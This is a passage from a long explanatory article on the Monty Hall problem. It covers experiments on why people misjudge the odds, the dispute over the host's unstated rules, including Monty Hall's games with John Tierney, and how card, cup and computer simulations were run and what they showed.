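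In the first of four experiments, researchers randomly assigned 32 students to a game with 3 boxes or one with 100. One box contained $20 and each of the others a dollar. The host explained that he would eliminate only boxes without the $20, then opened all but one of the boxes the student had not chosen. Very few students switched in the game with 3 boxes. Across all four experiments, adding options made people more likely to switch, which was the correct choice, but did not change their estimates of the probability of winning. They still believed that the two remaining boxes were equally good.

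This is good evidence that people's choices don't always match their judgments of the odds. It is weaker evidence about memory, because a game with 100 boxes differs from the original in more than the number of things to remember. For example, a host who opens 98 boxes and skips one looks as though he is avoiding something. The result also suggests that vos Savant's example of a million doors may persuade people to switch without persuading them that the even-odds answer is wrong. Allison Parshall, who wrote the article in Scientific American, had this experience with 100 doors. She accepted that she should switch, "but only reluctantly", and still felt drawn to 50–50.

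The explanation closest to the flaw in the argument is that people don't take into account how the host chose which door to open. They might not know how his choice depends on where the car is, or they might know but not use it. Wilcox (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*. He recruited people online who had never heard of the problem, paid them $9 plus a $6 bonus for correct answers to some of the questions, and had 50 of them answer without any training. These 50 gave the probability that the host would open door C if the car was behind door A, which was their own, and if it was behind door B. They then gave the probabilities that the car was behind A and B after he had opened C.

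Of the 50, 40 gave the correct probabilities of 50% and 100% for the host's choice of door and still judged the two doors equally likely. None of the 50 arrived at 1/3 and 2/3. The 40 had everything that Bayes' rule needs but apparently didn't see that the numbers were relevant to the question. Wilcox calls this likelihood neglect.

Wilcox's participants all knew the host's rule, because he excluded anyone who could not say which doors the host was able to open. He also asked them about the host's probabilities just before asking about the car. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would think of the host unprompted. More surprisingly, it shows that prompting is not enough, which fits with Mueser and Granberg's finding that a clear statement of the rule did not help their students.

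A second group of 50 first learned to solve a four-prisoner version of the prisoners problem by imagining repetitions and counting the ones that fit the evidence. For the game show, this might mean imagining 30 games, keeping the 15 in which the host opens C, and noting that the car is behind B in 10 of them. In this group, 16 people gave 1/3 and 2/3, and the number showing likelihood neglect fell to 13. The training was more demanding, and 28 of the 124 people who started it did not finish, compared with 8 of 108 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect who was willing to finish.

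An earlier experiment also improved people's reasoning by directing their attention to the host. In *The psychology of the Monty Hall problem*, Krauss and Wang (2003) tested students at German universities. One version of the question asked them to take the host's point of view and go through the possible positions of the car. It then asked how often the contestant would win, rather than for a probability, and did not specify which door the host had opened. Of the 34 students who got this version, 38% both stated the 2/3 chance of winning by switching and derived it, compared with 3% of the 67 students who got a standard version. Krauss and Wang attribute the improvement mostly to the combination of counting and taking the host's view.

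A replication of their experiment found an effect about half the size of the original. Kemmann (2024), in the self-published report *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, had 75 usable participants and obtained a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold for significance. The report also describes an earlier attempt by Wilcox in 2018 that ended with only 19 usable participants, none of whom gave a correct justification in either version. Even in the original study, most of the students who had this help did not give a correct justification.

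The experiments are consistent with one explanation for why people judge the doors equal and another for why they stay. People judge the doors equal because they don't connect the host's rule to the position of the car, and because a rule about equal chances comes easily to mind. Believing the doors equal, they stay because they would rather not give up the one they have. Limited working memory may contribute to the mistaken judgment, though Stibel and colleagues' experiment shows that adding options does not necessarily make people choose worse.

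### Why expertise was so little protection

The academics who wrote to vos Savant were wrong less often than her other correspondents, but most were still wrong. Mueser and Granberg went through more than 1,000 of the letters and found very few writers who had correctly and completely recognised the role of the host's rule. No experiment recorded what the mathematicians were thinking when they wrote, so any account of their mistake has to rely on the letters and on what they and their colleagues said about such problems.

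One likely reason is that mathematicians took it for a familiar problem. Many standard exercises begin with three equally likely options, rule one out, and then rescale the probabilities of the other two. Someone who has taken that last step hundreds of times may not notice that it is valid only under a certain condition. Mueser and Granberg similarly argue that statisticians, like everyone else, attend to the features that have mattered in the problems they routinely face, and that a host's unstated policy is rarely one of them. Alvarado puts more of the blame on how probability is taught, with dependence between events kept in the background.

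Diaconis, whose first reactions to similar problems had been wrong "time after time", said that "our brains are just not wired to do probability problems very well." If one of the country's best-known probabilists could not rely on his intuition, there is little reason to think a topologist or an engineer could. Gardner had warned in 1959 that experts could blunder more easily in probability than in any other branch of mathematics. Perhaps the main difference between Diaconis and the letter-writers was that he had seen his intuition fail.

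Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had the same trouble when his friend and fellow mathematician Andrew Vázsonyi showed him the problem. According to Vázsonyi's account, retold in Scientific American, Erdős demanded a reason for switching and, when he did not get one, asked "what's the matter with you?" Vázsonyi apologised that he had no commonsense explanation. He later guessed that Erdős thought of probability as something attached to physical objects. On that view, it is hard to see how two identical closed doors could have different chances, because the difference lies in what the contestant knows about the host.

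Confidence then made checking seem unnecessary. Someone who recognises a familiar exercise is more likely to look for the other person's error than to test their own answer. The critics also had reason to feel safe, since most people they might have asked would have agreed with them. Vos Savant told Scientific American that the puzzle's lasting lesson was how firmly people hold to their earlier judgments, "especially when we feel certain".

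Yet the even-odds argument was easy to check, even without playing the game. It gives the contestant's door a chance of 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so a contestant who always stays would win half of all games. But that contestant wins only a third, because, as Johanson had pointed out to Cecil Adams, someone who always stays might as well not have the option of switching. Mathematicians who had taken the argument one line further would have found that it contradicts its own first step.

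## Did the question say enough about the host?

The even-odds argument contradicts itself only if the host opens a door and offers the switch in every game. If he does so only in some games, staying could win half of the games with an offer but only a third of all games. The question in Parade did not rule this out, so readers had to work out for themselves what the host would have done if the car had been behind a different door.

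The critics' best defence is that nothing in the question obliged the host to open a door. Even a host who always avoids the prize, as vos Savant's answer said he would, might choose whether to open a door based on whether the contestant has already picked the car. Mueser and Granberg point out that the usual wording describes a single instance of the host's behaviour, which many different rules could have produced.

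Readers could not have learned the host's rule for offering a switch from television either. Hall told Selvin in 1975 that contestants could not exchange boxes once he had opened one. Tierney wrote that Hall could offer a switch but usually did not. Mueser and Granberg watched a dozen videotapes of the show and reported that contestants were sometimes, but not always, allowed to switch. These accounts don't quite agree, but none of them describes a host who always offers a switch.

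### Thirty games at Monty Hall's table

On Thursday 18 July 1991, Tierney played 30 games against Hall in Hall's dining room in Beverly Hills. Hall put three miniature cardboard doors on the table. An ignition key stood for the car, and a package of raisins and a roll of Life Savers stood for the goats.

For the first ten games Tierney stayed with his first choice, and he won four cars. For the next ten he switched, and he won eight. "So her answer's right: you should switch," Hall said. The standard rules predict about three cars and about seven, so both strategies did slightly better than expected. Ten games for each strategy is not many. (A player whose chance really was 1/2 would win at least eight games in ten about once in every 18 attempts.)

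Hall then read vos Savant's original column carefully and suggested more games. In the first, Tierney picked door No. 1. Hall opened that door, showed him a goat and told him he had won it. Tierney protested that Hall hadn't offered him the chance to switch. "Where does it say I have to let you switch every time?" Hall asked.

In the next game Tierney picked No. 1 again, and this time Hall opened No. 3 to show a goat. Tierney was about to switch when Hall pulled out a roll of bills and offered him $3,000 not to. Tierney refused, and Hall raised the offer in steps to $5,000. Tierney switched anyway and got a goat. Hall explained that he had known the car was behind No. 1 and had offered the money to make Tierney switch, because each higher offer made Tierney more convinced that the car was behind No. 2.

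Hall won the next eight games too. He opened Tierney's door and ended the game whenever it hid a goat, and offered a switch only when Tierney had picked the car. Following vos Savant's advice lost all ten games, and Tierney could have won only by staying when Hall offered the switch.

Tierney concluded that Hall might have violated the spirit of the problem but not its letter. Gardner and Diaconis had noticed the same loophole when they compared the Parade question with the versions they had analysed. Gardner said the problem was "not well-formed" unless it made clear that the host must always open an empty door and offer the switch. Otherwise, he said, a malevolent host could ensure that switching never won. He suggested that the host promise in advance to open another door and then offer a switch, and the Times printed a reworded question with such a promise alongside the story. Diaconis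 said that, strictly, "the question cannot be answered without knowing the motivation of the host."

Hall said much the same. A contestant should switch if the host must always open a door and offer the switch, but should be wary if the host has a choice, because "It all depends on his mood."

### What switching is worth under other rules

Suppose the contestant has picked No. 1 and the car is equally likely to be behind each door. Let *a* be the chance that the host opens No. 3, shows a goat and offers the switch if the car is behind No. 1. Let *b* be the chance that he does the same if the car is behind No. 2. These are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Once the host has opened No. 3 and made the offer, the odds of No. 1 against No. 2 are a : b, and switching wins with probability

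b / (a + b).

Mueser and Granberg give a more general formula that also covers cases where the car is more likely to start behind one door than another. The table applies the simpler formula to six hosts.

| Host's rule | a | b | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorant host, who opens either unchosen door at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if the first choice is the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
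| Offers a switch only if the first choice is a goat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bluffing host, who always offers a switch if the first choice is the car and half the time if it is a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat and offers a switch, but opens No. 3 with probability q when he could open either door | q | 1 | 1/(1 + q) |

The ignorant host reveals the car in about 100 of every 300 games, which spoils them. In the 200 games that remain, the contestant's first choice is right in 100, so switching wins the other 100. In The Straight Dope, Cecil Adams illustrated the same case with a lottery. Ten thousand people buy scratch-off tickets, one of which wins a car, and 9,998 of them find that they have lost. Neither of the last two ticket-holders should offer the other big money to exchange, because the losing tickets turned up by chance. A reader from Los Angeles accused Adams of misleading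 people with the lottery, which resembles vos Savant's game with a million doors except that the host in her game knows which doors to avoid.

The third host in the table is Hall in his last ten games. The fourth is his opposite, who wants the contestant to win and uses the offer as a hint. Together they show that if the host can choose when to offer a switch, the chance of winning by switching can be anything from 0 to 1.

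Adams thought a sensible host would bluff. If Hall offered a switch only to contestants who had picked the car, people would learn to refuse, so he would also have to offer it to some contestants who had picked a goat. Adams supposed that he offered it to half of them. In 300 games, 100 contestants pick the car and all of them get the offer, while 200 pick a goat and 100 of them get it. Switching therefore wins half of the games with an offer.

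If the bluffing host instead made the offer to a fraction r of the contestants who had picked a goat, switching would win with probability 2r / (1 + 2r). This exceeds 1/2 only when r does, so a contestant who suspects that most people with goats get no offer should stay.

Mueser and Granberg treat the same situation as a contest between a host who wants to keep the car and a contestant who wants to win it. If contestants might switch, the host does best to make the offer only to those who have picked the car, so switching always loses. A contestant who understands this will never switch, and will win a third of all games. The host can still make some offers to contestants who have picked a goat without giving them a reason to switch, as long as he opens No. 3 at least as often when the car is behind No. 1 as when it is behind No. 2. Adams's bluffing host only just meets this condition.

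People outside game theory have reached the same conclusion. Mueser and Granberg repeat advice from *Guys and Dolls*, in which a gambler's father tells him that if a stranger with a new pack of cards offers to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear, he should refuse, because he will end up with cider in his ear.

The last host in the table breaks only one of the standard rules. He always shows a goat and always offers the switch, but he may prefer one door when he could open either. Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2018), in *Monty Hall problem revisited once more*, start with the extreme cases. If q is 0, the host opens No. 3 only when he has to, so if it is open, the car must be behind No. 2. If q is 1, he opens No. 3 whenever it has a goat, so the contestant learns only that it has a goat, and the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car.

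The cases in between can be found by counting. In 300 games, the car is behind No. 2 in 100, and the host opens No. 3 in all of them. It is behind No. 1 in another 100, and he opens No. 3 in 100q of those. So when he opens No. 3, switching wins 100 games out of 100 + 100q, or 1/(1 + q). If he has no preference, q is 1/2 and the chance of winning by switching is again 2/3.

This figure never falls below 1/2, so a host with a favourite door cannot make switching a mistake. He also cannot change how often switching wins on average. A host who always prefers No. 3 opens it in 200 games out of 300, and switching wins 100 of them. He has to open No. 2 in the other 100 games, and switching wins them all, so it still wins 200 out of 300. Of the two missing rules, the one about offering a switch could therefore reverse vos Savant's advice, but the one about choosing between two goats could change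 only the probability she gave.

### Right advice, wrong proof?

The best-known academic criticism of vos Savant was about how the host chooses between two goats. In 1991 Morgan, Chaganty, Dahiya and Doviak published "Let's make a deal: The player's dilemma" in The American Statistician, the journal that had printed Selvin's letters. They agreed that the contestant should switch, but they called vos Savant's solution false. She had given the success rate of switching over all games instead of the conditional probability for a contestant who has seen No. 3 open, and the two numbers differ if the host has a favourite door.

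Morgan and colleagues were right that vos Savant skipped a step in her proof by assuming that the host has no favourite door, but the step is short. If he has no favourite, the two doors he might open are interchangeable, like gold and silver in Bertrand's boxes, so the overall 2/3 chance of winning by switching holds whichever one he opens. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, calls this the most elegant proof and notes that Morgan and colleagues used it in a rejoinder published with their paper.

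Vos Savant replied in the same journal later that year. "Pure probability is the paradigm," she wrote, adding that she had published no significant reason to see the host as more than "an agent of chance" who always opens a losing door and offers the switch. Morgan and colleagues answered that she had still not responded to their main point. In a way she had, because an agent of chance would have no favourite door, so 2/3 would be right for the particular contestant as well as on average. Mueser and Granberg make a different objection to her reply, that her printed question did not give readers enough detail to conclude that the host was such an agent.

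The mathematician Leonard Gillman made a related criticism. He argued that vos Savant had solved a different game, in which the contestant must decide whether to switch before the host opens a door. In that game, switching wins with probability 2/3 whatever the host's preference. Coutinho and colleagues think this criticism is unfair to her, since she clearly had in mind the original game with an unbiased host. They also point out that the distinction disappears over a long series of games.

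Hogbin, in *Morgan Criticism*, complains that before the 1991 paper the puzzle was "a simple problem with a simple solution". Fallis and Lewis, by contrast, argue that other popular arguments for switching are also faulty proofs. They test the arguments on hosts who follow different rules, find counterexamples to all of them, and warn that the same bad reasoning leads to errors in many other probability problems.

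The 1991 paper also contained a mistake, which Hogbin and Nijdam pointed out in a 2010 letter to The American Statistician. It concerned a contestant who doesn't know the host's preference and considers every value of q equally likely. This contestant's chance of winning by switching is exactly 2/3, but the paper gave about 0.69, the average of 1/(1 + q) over all values from 0 to 1. That average ignores the evidence from the opened door. The host is more likely to open No. 3 if he favours it, so seeing it open makes higher values of q more likely, and switching is less valuable at those values. A contestant who has no idea which door the host prefers can therefore treat him as having no preference. Morgan and colleagues accepted the correction. Gill adds that their response included part of Whitaker's original letter, which was even more ambiguous than the version in Parade.

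### A problem of modelling

Gill, a mathematician at Leiden University, thinks that both sides were arguing about the wrong question. Whitaker had asked what the contestant should do, and only the teachers of probability insisted on turning this into a request for a conditional probability. In Gill's view the real difficulty is one of modelling: deciding which mathematical problem the words describe, and which assumptions to add so that it has an answer. The more one assumes, the more one can conclude, but the fewer situations the conclusion covers. Gill gives three results, all of them for a host who always shows a goat and offers a switch:

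- If the contestant's first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, always switching wins 2/3 of the time.
- If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, switching wins with probability at least 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so no strategy does better than always switching.
- If, in addition, the host picks at random between two goats, switching wins with probability 2/3 whichever door he opens.

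The first result holds however the producers hide the car, as long as the contestant chooses a door at random, for example by rolling a die before the show. The first choice is then right with probability 1/3, and switching wins 2/3 of the time. Gill shows that choosing at random and then switching is the contestant's *minimax* strategy, the one with the highest worst-case chance of winning. The producers can prevent anyone from doing better by hiding the car at random and having the host choose at random between two goats.

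Gill also explains why statisticians could agree that the contestant should switch and still disagree about the probability that switching wins. Some take a probability to be a measure of what a person knows. For them, a contestant who has no reason to expect the host to favour either door should give No. 2 a probability of 2/3. Others take a probability to be a frequency over many repetitions, and would have to admit that they don't know it here, because they don't know the host's habits.

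A second paper, Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem...-s*, finds an ambiguity in the numbers themselves. They might be painted on the doors, or "No. 3" might just be a convenient name for whichever door the host opened. Vos Savant later said that she had meant the second. On that reading the host cannot have a preference for No. 3, and the distinction that Morgan and colleagues drew disappears. (Gill doubts that her various explanations all fit one reading.)

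None of this helps against Hall, though, because Gill takes it as "universally agreed" that the host always shows a goat and offers the switch. Gardner and Diaconis had said that this assumption was missing from the question. A contestant who chose a door beforehand by rolling a die and resolved to switch would have lost all of the last ten games in Hall's dining room.

### Does the ambiguity excuse the critics?

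Vos Savant told Tierney that her original statement had been ambiguous. She said that the missing assumption was minor, that her later columns should have made it obvious, and that the ambiguity did not excuse the professors. She would not have minded if they had raised that objection, "because it would mean they really understood the problem."

In a 1996 book, vos Savant wrote that she had read nearly 3,000 of the letters. Nearly all of them, she said, insisted that the chances were even because two options remained, or made an equivalent mistake. Very few raised the question's ambiguity, and none of the letters she had printed did. She was defending herself, and nobody can check her count. But Mueser and Granberg, who had no stake in the argument, also found that very few of the thousand or more letters they read showed an understanding of the host's role.

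Adams's mail is further evidence. In his retraction, he had listed for readers the assumptions behind the 2/3 answer and called one of them, that Hall always opens a door, unreasonable. Emerson Kamarose of San Jose nevertheless wrote that a host who opens a door and offers a choice "is starting a new game", so the odds must be 50-50. Other readers argued much the same, and none of the letters Adams printed discussed whether Hall always opened a door.

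The defence also doesn't justify the critics' answer. If the question left out the host's rule, the correct response was that the answer depends on it, as Diaconis said, but the critics told vos Savant that the answer was 1/2. A few rules give 1/2, but the critics proposed none of them. In the most natural one, the host doesn't know where the car is, but in the question he does. Under the rule Hall used to beat Tierney, both 1/2 and 2/3 are wrong.

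The excuse also weakened over time. In December vos Savant wrote that she could and would lift an empty shell whichever shell the reader's finger was on, the rule her first column had left out. The nine critics she printed in February wrote after that. The students in Mueser and Granberg's experiment gave the even-odds answer just as readily when the question stated the rule in full.

In fairness to the critics, almost everyone missed the gap. Mueser and Granberg could not find a published version of the three prisoners problem that fully stated the warden's rule, because every version left him free to refuse to answer. Gardner's version presumably had the same gap. Even after the Times story, a game theory textbook, a statistics textbook, a biography of Erdős and three broadcasts of the radio show *Car Talk* repeated the game-show question without the host's rule, as if it were complete.

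Critics who overlooked the gap were therefore not the only capable people to do so, but they cannot claim it as the reason for their answer. The ambiguity excuses the few who told vos Savant that the answer depended on the host. It might also excuse a reader who would have stayed because Hall could not be trusted. The rest gave the wrong answer for the game she meant, and there is no sign that they had a different one in mind.

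## How were the card, cup and computer trials run, and what did they show?

Vos Savant's question did not fully state the host's rules, but the trials she proposed required them, because whoever played the host needed instructions. The trials tested the game she had meant, but could not show whether readers should have guessed its rules. A trial is one play of the game, by hand or by computer, with the result recorded. A simulation is many trials run under stated rules to estimate how often each strategy wins.

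### Three playing cards

The December column suggested playing with another person as the host, using two jokers for the goats and an ace for the prize. Vos Savant left the details to her readers, but one way to play is this:

1. The host shuffles the three cards, lays them face down in a row and looks at them without letting the contestant see.
2. The contestant points to a card.
3. The host turns over a joker from the other two cards. If both are jokers, he tosses a coin to choose between them.
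4. The contestant takes either the first card (staying) or the other face-down card (switching), and someone writes down whether it was the ace.

One of the two face-down cards is always the ace, so switching wins whenever staying loses, and vice versa. The players can therefore record a result for both strategies after every game, which gives them twice as many results from the same number of deals.

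### Cups, a penny and a die

For the schools, vos Savant wrote a stricter procedure. She asked each class to send her a chart of all its games and a letter repeating how it had played them, so that she could check that the methods matched. Her February column, which d’Pug reprints, gave these steps:

1. Label three paper cups No. 1, No. 2 and No. 3.
2. While the contestant looks away, the host throws a die until it shows 1, 2 or 3, and hides a penny under that cup.
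3. The contestant throws the die in the same way and points to the cup with that number.
4. The host purposely lifts a losing cup from the two that the contestant did not choose.
5. The contestant stays, and lifts the chosen cup to see whether it covers the penny. The class plays 200 games like this and counts the wins.
6. The class plays another 200 games in which the contestant switches, and lifts the cup that nobody has chosen.

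The die prevents a bias that the players might not notice. If the host and the contestant both chose the middle cup too often, staying would win more than a third of the games. Strictly, only one of them needs the die, because if the contestant points at random, it doesn't matter where the host hides the penny. A die shows 1, 2 or 3 on half its throws, so the host and the contestant each need two throws per game on average, or about 1,600 throws for the full 400 games.

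The instructions don't say how the host should choose when both of the other cups are empty. This doesn't affect the average chance of winning, but it means the schools did not measure the chance that Morgan and colleagues insisted on, for a contestant who has picked No. 1 and seen No. 3 opened. A class could have estimated that chance by counting only those games, but they make up about one game in six, or 33 of the 200 switching games, which is too few for a precise estimate.

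A gap in the host's instructions can distort the results more. On a physics mailing list, Ludwik Kowalski proposed 50 games with paper cups, using a scrap of red paper as the car and two white scraps as goats. His one rule for the host was never to reveal the car before the contestant's second choice. Mallinckrodt (2002), in *Re: A game strategy*, replied that a host could obey this rule and still offer the switch only to contestants who had picked the car. Vos Savant's trial avoids this problem because her host lifts a cup in every game.

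### A short program

A computer can play both the host and the contestant. The steps are much the same in any programming language:

1. Pick 1, 2 or 3 at random as the car's door.
2. Pick 1, 2 or 3 at random as the contestant's door.
3. Find the doors that are neither the car's nor the contestant's. If there is one, the host opens it. If there are two, he opens one of them at random.
4. Find the door that a switching contestant would take, by subtracting the numbers of the contestant's door and the open door from 6. (This works because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.)
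5. If the contestant's door has the car, add one to the wins for staying. If the other closed door has it, add one to the wins for switching.
6. Repeat for as many games as required, then divide each total by the number of games.

Rosetta Code's *Monty Hall problem*, a collection of programs for this task in many languages, includes one that uses the subtraction in step 4.

In *Don't Mess with Marilyn!*, Brandt, who studied brain images at the University of Texas Medical School, turned vos Savant's cup instructions into a C program that represented the three doors as three binary digits. Suppose the digits stand for No. 1, No. 2 and No. 3 from left to right. If the car is behind No. 2, it is 010, and reversing every digit gives the goats, 101. If the contestant picks No. 1, or 100, reversing the digits gives the doors the host may open, 011. Only the last digit is 1 in both 101 and 011, so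 the host opens No. 3. The program finds the door for switching in the same way. The doors not chosen are 011 and the doors not open are 110, and only the middle digit is 1 in both, so the contestant switches to No. 2 and gets the car. If the contestant first picked the car, the host can open either of the other two doors, and the program has to choose one.

Brandt pointed out that the program uses the open door to score switching but not to score staying, and he called this the key to the problem. He made a good point about staying, because if the host's action plays no part in the score, it cannot raise the contestant's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. The remark about switching is less helpful, because a program can score switching without a host.

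d’Pug’s program counts a win for switching whenever the first pick is a goat. Switching won 66.54% of 10,000 games in one run and 66.19% in another. The method is correct, but it should not persuade a doubter, because the programmer has written in the step that the doubter disputes. The website Statistics By Jim outlines a five-step simulation in which the host never opens a door. Its author reports that "deniers" have dismissed every program that favours switching as "garbage in, garbage out". They are wrong about the answer, but it is reasonable to want a simulation that includes the host's part. Kowalski had a similar worry that people who play the game online cannot tell whether the code really plays the game or only displays the result that its author expects.

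### What the schools and Los Alamos reported

The largest school trial that vos Savant mentioned in her July column came from Eloise Rudy of Furman University in South Carolina. Rudy taught graduate mathematics to teachers, most of whom thought that vos Savant was wrong. Twenty-five teachers each had their middle or high school students play at least 400 games. Together they played 14,800, and Rudy wrote that they were convinced the contestant should switch.

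Rudy's letter, as printed, did not include the number of games won by switching, and neither did any of the other letters from schools. Their writers wrote more about the gasps and astonished faces. At a school in Brooklyn, 240 students designed the experiment with their science teachers, and while still practising, all of them began to see that switching won more often. A doctor in Florida tried the trial himself, using an aspirin instead of the penny in case he needed it afterwards.

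Vos Savant's summary of the hand-played trials included no totals from the charts she had asked for, and classes with odd results may have been less likely to write in. The school trials therefore seem to be weaker evidence than their number suggests, although the next calculation shows that few classes could have had odd results.

The only letter with a winning percentage came from G. P. DeVault of Los Alamos National Laboratory. After "considerable discussion and vacillation" there, two of his colleagues programmed the problem independently. Switching won 66.7% of 1,000,000 trials, which took the computer less than a second. A pair of students playing one game every twenty seconds, day and night, would need about 230 days. Two people working independently are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, although they could still share a misunderstanding about the host.

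### How much evidence a trial gives

Hall's 20 games with Tierney were only weak evidence for the correct answer. Under the standard rules, switching wins with probability 2/3 and staying loses with probability 2/3. If the even-odds answer were right, both probabilities would be 1/2. A switching win or a staying loss is therefore 4/3 times as probable under the correct answer as under even odds, while a switching loss or a staying win is only 2/3 times as probable (1/3 divided by 1/2).

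Tierney won eight of his ten switching games and lost six of his ten staying games. That makes 14 results of the kind that favours the correct answer and 6 of the other kind. Multiplying the ratios gives

(4/3)¹⁴ × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 4.9.

The results of the games are therefore about five times as likely under the correct answer as under the other. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two answers equally likely should be about 83% sure of the correct one after seeing them. A critic who had given it one chance in a hundred should have raised that to about one in twenty-one, and could reasonably have stayed unconvinced.

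Under the standard rules, a typical game multiplies the odds that switching wins two-thirds of the time, rather than half, by only about 1.06. Twenty games multiply those odds by about 3, and it takes about 80 to multiply them by 100. Johanson had told Cecil Adams that 20 rounds would soon make the better strategy obvious. If players score both strategies in each of 20 rounds, switching comes out ahead about nine times in ten, but it would also come out ahead about four times in ten if the two strategies were equally good.

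The 200 games that vos Savant asked for distinguish the two answers much better. The standard deviation measures how far a result typically strays from its expected value, and for n games with a chance p of winning each it equals √(np(1 − p)). A player who switches in all 200 games should win about 133 if the chance of winning is 2/3, the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If the chance is 1/2, the player should win about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1. These expected totals are nearly five standard deviations apart. A class that chose between the two answers by whether it won more or fewer than 117 games, the halfway point, would be wrong about one time in a hundred at most. A result of exactly 133 wins is about 66,000 times as likely if the chance is 2/3 as if it is 1/2.

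UC San Diego's *NOW PLAYING*, a web page that accompanies an online version of the game, gives ranges that should contain the number of wins 95% of the time. The table compares some of these ranges with those for even odds.

| Games | Wins by staying | Wins if the odds were even | Wins by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0–5 | 2–7 | 3–9 |
| 51 | 10–23 | 19–32 | 27–40 |
| 99 | 24–42 | 40–59 | 57–75 |
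| 150 | 38–61 | 63–87 | 88–111 |
| 201 | 54–80 | 87–114 | 120–146 |

A contestant who wins four or five of nine games could be following either strategy, or the odds could be even. The ranges of likely wins for these three possibilities still overlap slightly at 99 games but no longer do at 150. The 200 games vos Savant chose were about the fewest that would give nearly every class a clear result from each strategy.

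Each class also played 200 games in which the player stayed. If the correct answer holds, the games lost by staying and the games won by switching should total about 267 out of 400, compared with 200 under even odds. A class that followed the instructions would get a total closer to 200 only about once in 5,000 times. So even with a thousand schools taking part, one should expect nearly unanimous reports. If the critics had been right, almost every class would have reported something close to a tie.

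Chance had little effect on the Los Alamos result. Over a million games, the standard deviation of the percentage won is about 0.05 percentage points, so a result of 66.7% fits the correct answer of two-thirds and is more than 300 standard deviations from 50%.

### Programs that give the wrong answer

Running more games reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a mistake in the program. *Monty Hall Problem Put to the Test* (Shermer, 2009) includes a letter from Douglas Millar, a reader who wrote a simulation to settle the problem. Switching won 62.2% of his first 100,000 games. Millar thought this was odd and ran 1,000,000 games, but got 62.2% again. Suspecting that his doors were not random enough, he rewrote the function that chose them and got 66.43% in another 100,000 games.

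Millar was right to be suspicious. With 100,000 games, the standard deviation is about 0.15 percentage points, so 62.2% was 30 standard deviations below the expected 66.7%, while 66.43% was within normal variation. Switching wins exactly when the first pick misses the car, so the contestant's door and the car's door must have matched in 37.8% of the games instead of about 33.3%. Millar's letter doesn't describe the faulty function, but a common programming mistake has a similar effect. If a programmer generates a random number between 0 and 2 and rounds it to the nearest whole number, the middle door comes up half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If both the car's door and the contestant's door are chosen this way, they match in 37.5% of games and switching wins 62.5%.

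Millar's error gave a number that matched neither answer, but other errors give exactly the number a critic expects. Discover's *Monty Hall of Fame* quotes a reader, M. S., who objected to a column about the problem in 2006. M. S. wrote that "a simple computer simulation" of a few thousand games would show staying to win 50% of the time. Luck could not produce that figure, because staying wins about 1,000 of 3,000 games under the standard rules, and 1,500 wins would be 19 standard deviations too many. M. S. either had not run the program or had simulated a different game.

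A simulated contestant who chooses at random between the two closed doors wins half of all games, the average of the results for staying and switching. Rosetta Code's collection includes a program that correctly treats this as a separate strategy. In its sample output, the random choice won 49.91% of 10,000 games, against 66.55% for switching. Somebody who programmed only the random choice would have simulated vos Savant's little green woman, but might believe they had simulated the contestant.

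A subtler mistake is to make the host ignorant of where the car is. Rosenthal's *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2005) describes a host who slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door that happens not to have the car. The two closed doors are then equally likely to have the car. Walter Brameld, a reader of Shermer's blog, did not believe this until he wrote a simulation.

A program with an ignorant host also has to do something with the games in which he reveals the car. These are a third of all games, and the results depend on how the programmer treats them:

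| What the program does when the host reveals the car | Staying wins | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counts a loss for both strategies | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lets a switching contestant take the revealed car | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Dropping the spoiled games gives the usual even odds for an ignorant host. UC San Diego's page does the equivalent with a picture of a roulette wheel, which the player spins again if it lands on a spoiled game. Counting the spoiled games as losses leaves each strategy with 100 wins out of 300. The two figures then add up to only 2/3, so the programmer should notice that something is missing. The last treatment, which another reader of Shermer's blog proposed, gives the same figures as the standard rules even though the host is ignorant, so a program can print 66.7% while simulating the wrong game.

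A programmer can easily simulate an ignorant host by accident. A program might naturally choose the host's door by generating a random number from 1 to 3 and trying again if it matches the contestant's door or the car's. If the program regenerates only the host's number, it follows the standard rules. If it restarts the whole game, it throws out two-thirds of the games in which the first pick was wrong and only one-third of those in which it was right. Staying and switching then each win half of the remaining games, which is what M. S. claimed.

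Mallinckrodt described another way for a host's behavior to produce an answer of 1/2. Before each game, this host decides whether to offer a switch, and he offers one in half the games. In six million games, a contestant who switches whenever possible wins one million of the three million games without an offer and two million of the three million with one, or half of the total. Counting only the games with an offer would give 2/3.

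Some programmers write the answer they expect into the program. The reader of Shermer's blog who proposed taking the revealed car had argued with his brother about vos Savant's column, and each wrote a program. His gave 66.5% for switching and his brother's gave 50%. When he read his brother's program, he found a line that forced the 50% result.

In July 1991, vos Savant wrote that many people had tried the experiment on computers, "fearlessly programming them in hundreds of different ways", and that they had "fared a little less well" than those who played by hand. She did not list their mistakes, but those described above may explain why. Her cup instructions specified what the host must do, whereas each programmer had to write code for the host. People playing with cups also notice some errors immediately, such as the host lifting a cup and finding the penny, while a program with the same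 error keeps counting the results.

Most programmers still coded the host's behavior correctly, including some who expected even odds. The Straight Dope reported that several doubters had written programs that, to their surprise, proved them wrong.

### Dealing the cards shows why

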